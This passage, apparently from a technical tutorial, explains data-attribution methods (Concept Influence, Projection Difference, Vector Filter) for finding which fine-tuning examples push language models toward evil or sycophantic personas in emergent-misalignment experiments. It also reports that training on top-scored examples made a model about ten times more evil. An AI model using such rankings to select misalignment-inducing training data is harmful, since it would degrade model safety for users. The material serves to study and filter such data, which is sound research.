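If a gain comes from a shared direction, it makes sense to ask which examples pushed the model in that direction. This is what Kowal and colleagues do with Concept Influence. They choose a vector $v$ that represents a concept at some layer, such as the direction that separates "evil" replies from ordinary ones. The strength of the concept for a test input $x$ is $f_v(x)=v\cdot a(x)$, where $a(x)$ is the hidden state. They then put the gradient of $f_v$ into the influence function, in place of the gradient of the loss on a test answer:

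$$I_v(z)=\nabla_\theta f_v(x)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \ell(z).$$

Apart from its sign, this estimates how far training on example $z$ moves the hidden state for $x$ along $v$. The test inputs are replies from the fine-tuned model that show the trait strongly, usually the top five.

The formula takes as much computation as an ordinary influence function, so Kowal and colleagues derive cheaper versions in steps. They first replace the Hessian with the identity matrix. By the chain rule, the score becomes

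$$v^\top J_x J_z^\top g_z ,$$

where $J$ is the derivative of the hidden state with respect to the parameters and $g_z$ is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the hidden state. The product $J_xJ_z^\top$ is a kernel, which describes how far training on $z$ moves the hidden state for $x$. Replacing it with the identity as well leaves $v\cdot g_z$, and the test input drops out of the formula.

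This simplification is exact if fine-tuning trains only a single vector added at that layer, because $J$ is then the identity for every input. The simplified score therefore assumes that all inputs share the same change, and it should be most reliable when they do.

The gradient still requires a backward pass. Projection Difference replaces it with a difference between two hidden states, one for the training answer $y$ and one for the answer $y'$ that the model would give by itself:

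$$v\cdot\big[a(x_z,y)-a(x_z,y')\big].$$

This is a plausible substitute for the gradient, though the derivation doesn't prove that the two are proportional. Vector Filter uses only $v\cdot a(x_z,y)$ and leaves out the model's own answer, so it can give a high score to an example that the model already predicts well, like example C in the one-step derivation.

| Method | Seconds for 1,000 examples |
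|---|---|
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |
| Influence function | 1,161 |
| Projection Difference | 142 |
| Vector Filter | 57 |

The times for the upper two methods don't include computing the inverse Hessian. Projection Difference is 8.2 times as fast as an influence function, and Vector Filter is 20.4 times as fast.

Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using four data sets known to cause emergent misalignment: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and wrong answers to school mathematics problems. Half the examples in each set were harmless. The researchers ranked the examples, removed the highest or lowest ranked, fine-tuned again, and had a language model rate the replies for evil or sycophancy.

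For evil replies from Qwen, Concept Influence beat the ordinary influence function on all four data sets. Training on the 10 to 20 per cent of examples with the highest scores could make the model more evil than training on the full mixture. On insecure code, training on the full data gave an evil score of about 1 out of 100, and training on the selected examples gave about ten times that. So the examples differed in how strongly they made the model evil, unlike those in the calculation with "The", which all had equal effects.

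The methods that need less compute did well when the training data resembled the test questions, as with opinions and medical advice. Projection Difference gave the best results for sycophancy on those two data sets. On the mathematics mistakes, which look nothing like evil replies, Vector Filter sometimes failed completely. Training on a wrong sum may push a model towards a harmful persona even if the hidden state for that example doesn't point that way. The Hessian and the kernel, which the methods that need less compute leave out, seem to matter most in such cases.

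Another experiment used OASST1, a real set of conversations of which 2 to 3 per cent are toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all of it raised the model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5 per cent of examples that Vector Filter rated safest produced the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. The result is useful for filtering data, although the differences in the evil score are small on a scale of 100. It is weaker evidence about attribution, because a filter that only detected toxic text might have done as well.

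Attributing a direction also changes which features of the training data get high influence scores. Kowal and colleagues grouped the training examples by sparse-autoencoder features and summed each group's influence. For a harmful reply that recommended a weapon but also mentioned identity checks and freedom of speech, the ordinary influence function gave high scores to groups about legal terms, tax relief and cooking. Concept Influence gave high scores to groups about conspiracy theories, crime and historical oppression, which are much closer to the trait than to the reply's incidental wording.

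A direction may not depend on the examples that push hardest along it. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) looked for the examples responsible for a network's internal representation of a concept. It found that no small subset was critical, and that the network still learned the concept without the top-ranked examples.

### Telling a shared change from a specific one

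A developer can test whether a shared vector accounts for a gain by adding the vector to the base model's hidden states. For the Vienna question, they would average the difference between the two models' hidden states over other questions, add that average to the base model's hidden states, and measure the gain. Suppose this raises the probability of "Danube" from 0.1 to 0.3, while the full fine-tune raises it to 0.4. The vector then recovers 1.10 of the 1.39 nats gained in log-probability, or 79 per cent. The developer must compute the vector and choose its strength without using the Vienna question. As a control, a vector of the same length in an unrelated direction should recover much less.

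Another useful test is to remove the shared direction from the fine-tuned model, as Minder and colleagues did. This shows whether the model relies on it, while adding the direction shows whether it is enough to produce the gain.

The other experiment, described earlier, compares removing the nearest pairs with removing random ones. The random group controls for the general effect of having less data, as *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026) explains for image generators. Repeating the comparison with different numbers of pairs removed, for example 50, 500 and 2,500, helps, with the same number of training steps each time. If the gain comes from a shared change, the two results will stay close, and both may stay high until most of the data is removed.

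The effect of removing the "nearest" training examples can depend on how nearness is measured. On the factual benchmark in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, BM25 found 76 per cent of the documents that stated the tested facts. But removing the documents it selected lowered accuracy by only 15 points, less than removing those selected by the corrected gradient methods. A developer who tried only BM25 might have concluded that no particular documents mattered much, so it is best to try several rankings before deciding that a gain comes from a shared change.

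The two experiments can disagree, which is itself informative.

| Does the vector recover most of the gain? | Do the nearest examples matter more than random ones? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | A shared vector that most of the data supports |
| Yes | Yes | A shared vector that a minority of the data supports, such as bad advice mixed with ordinary answers |
| No | Yes | Learning from particular examples |
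| No | No | A stronger existing mechanism, or a fact that many examples teach |

The last row is the hardest to resolve. To test for a stronger mechanism, the developer can use cross-model patching to check whether a few components from the fine-tuned model give the base model the same gain. To test for a fact that many examples teach, the developer can remove every pair that mentions the Danube or Vienna, whatever its rank, and fine-tune again. If "Danube" still becomes more likely, the gain didn't require any of those pairs.
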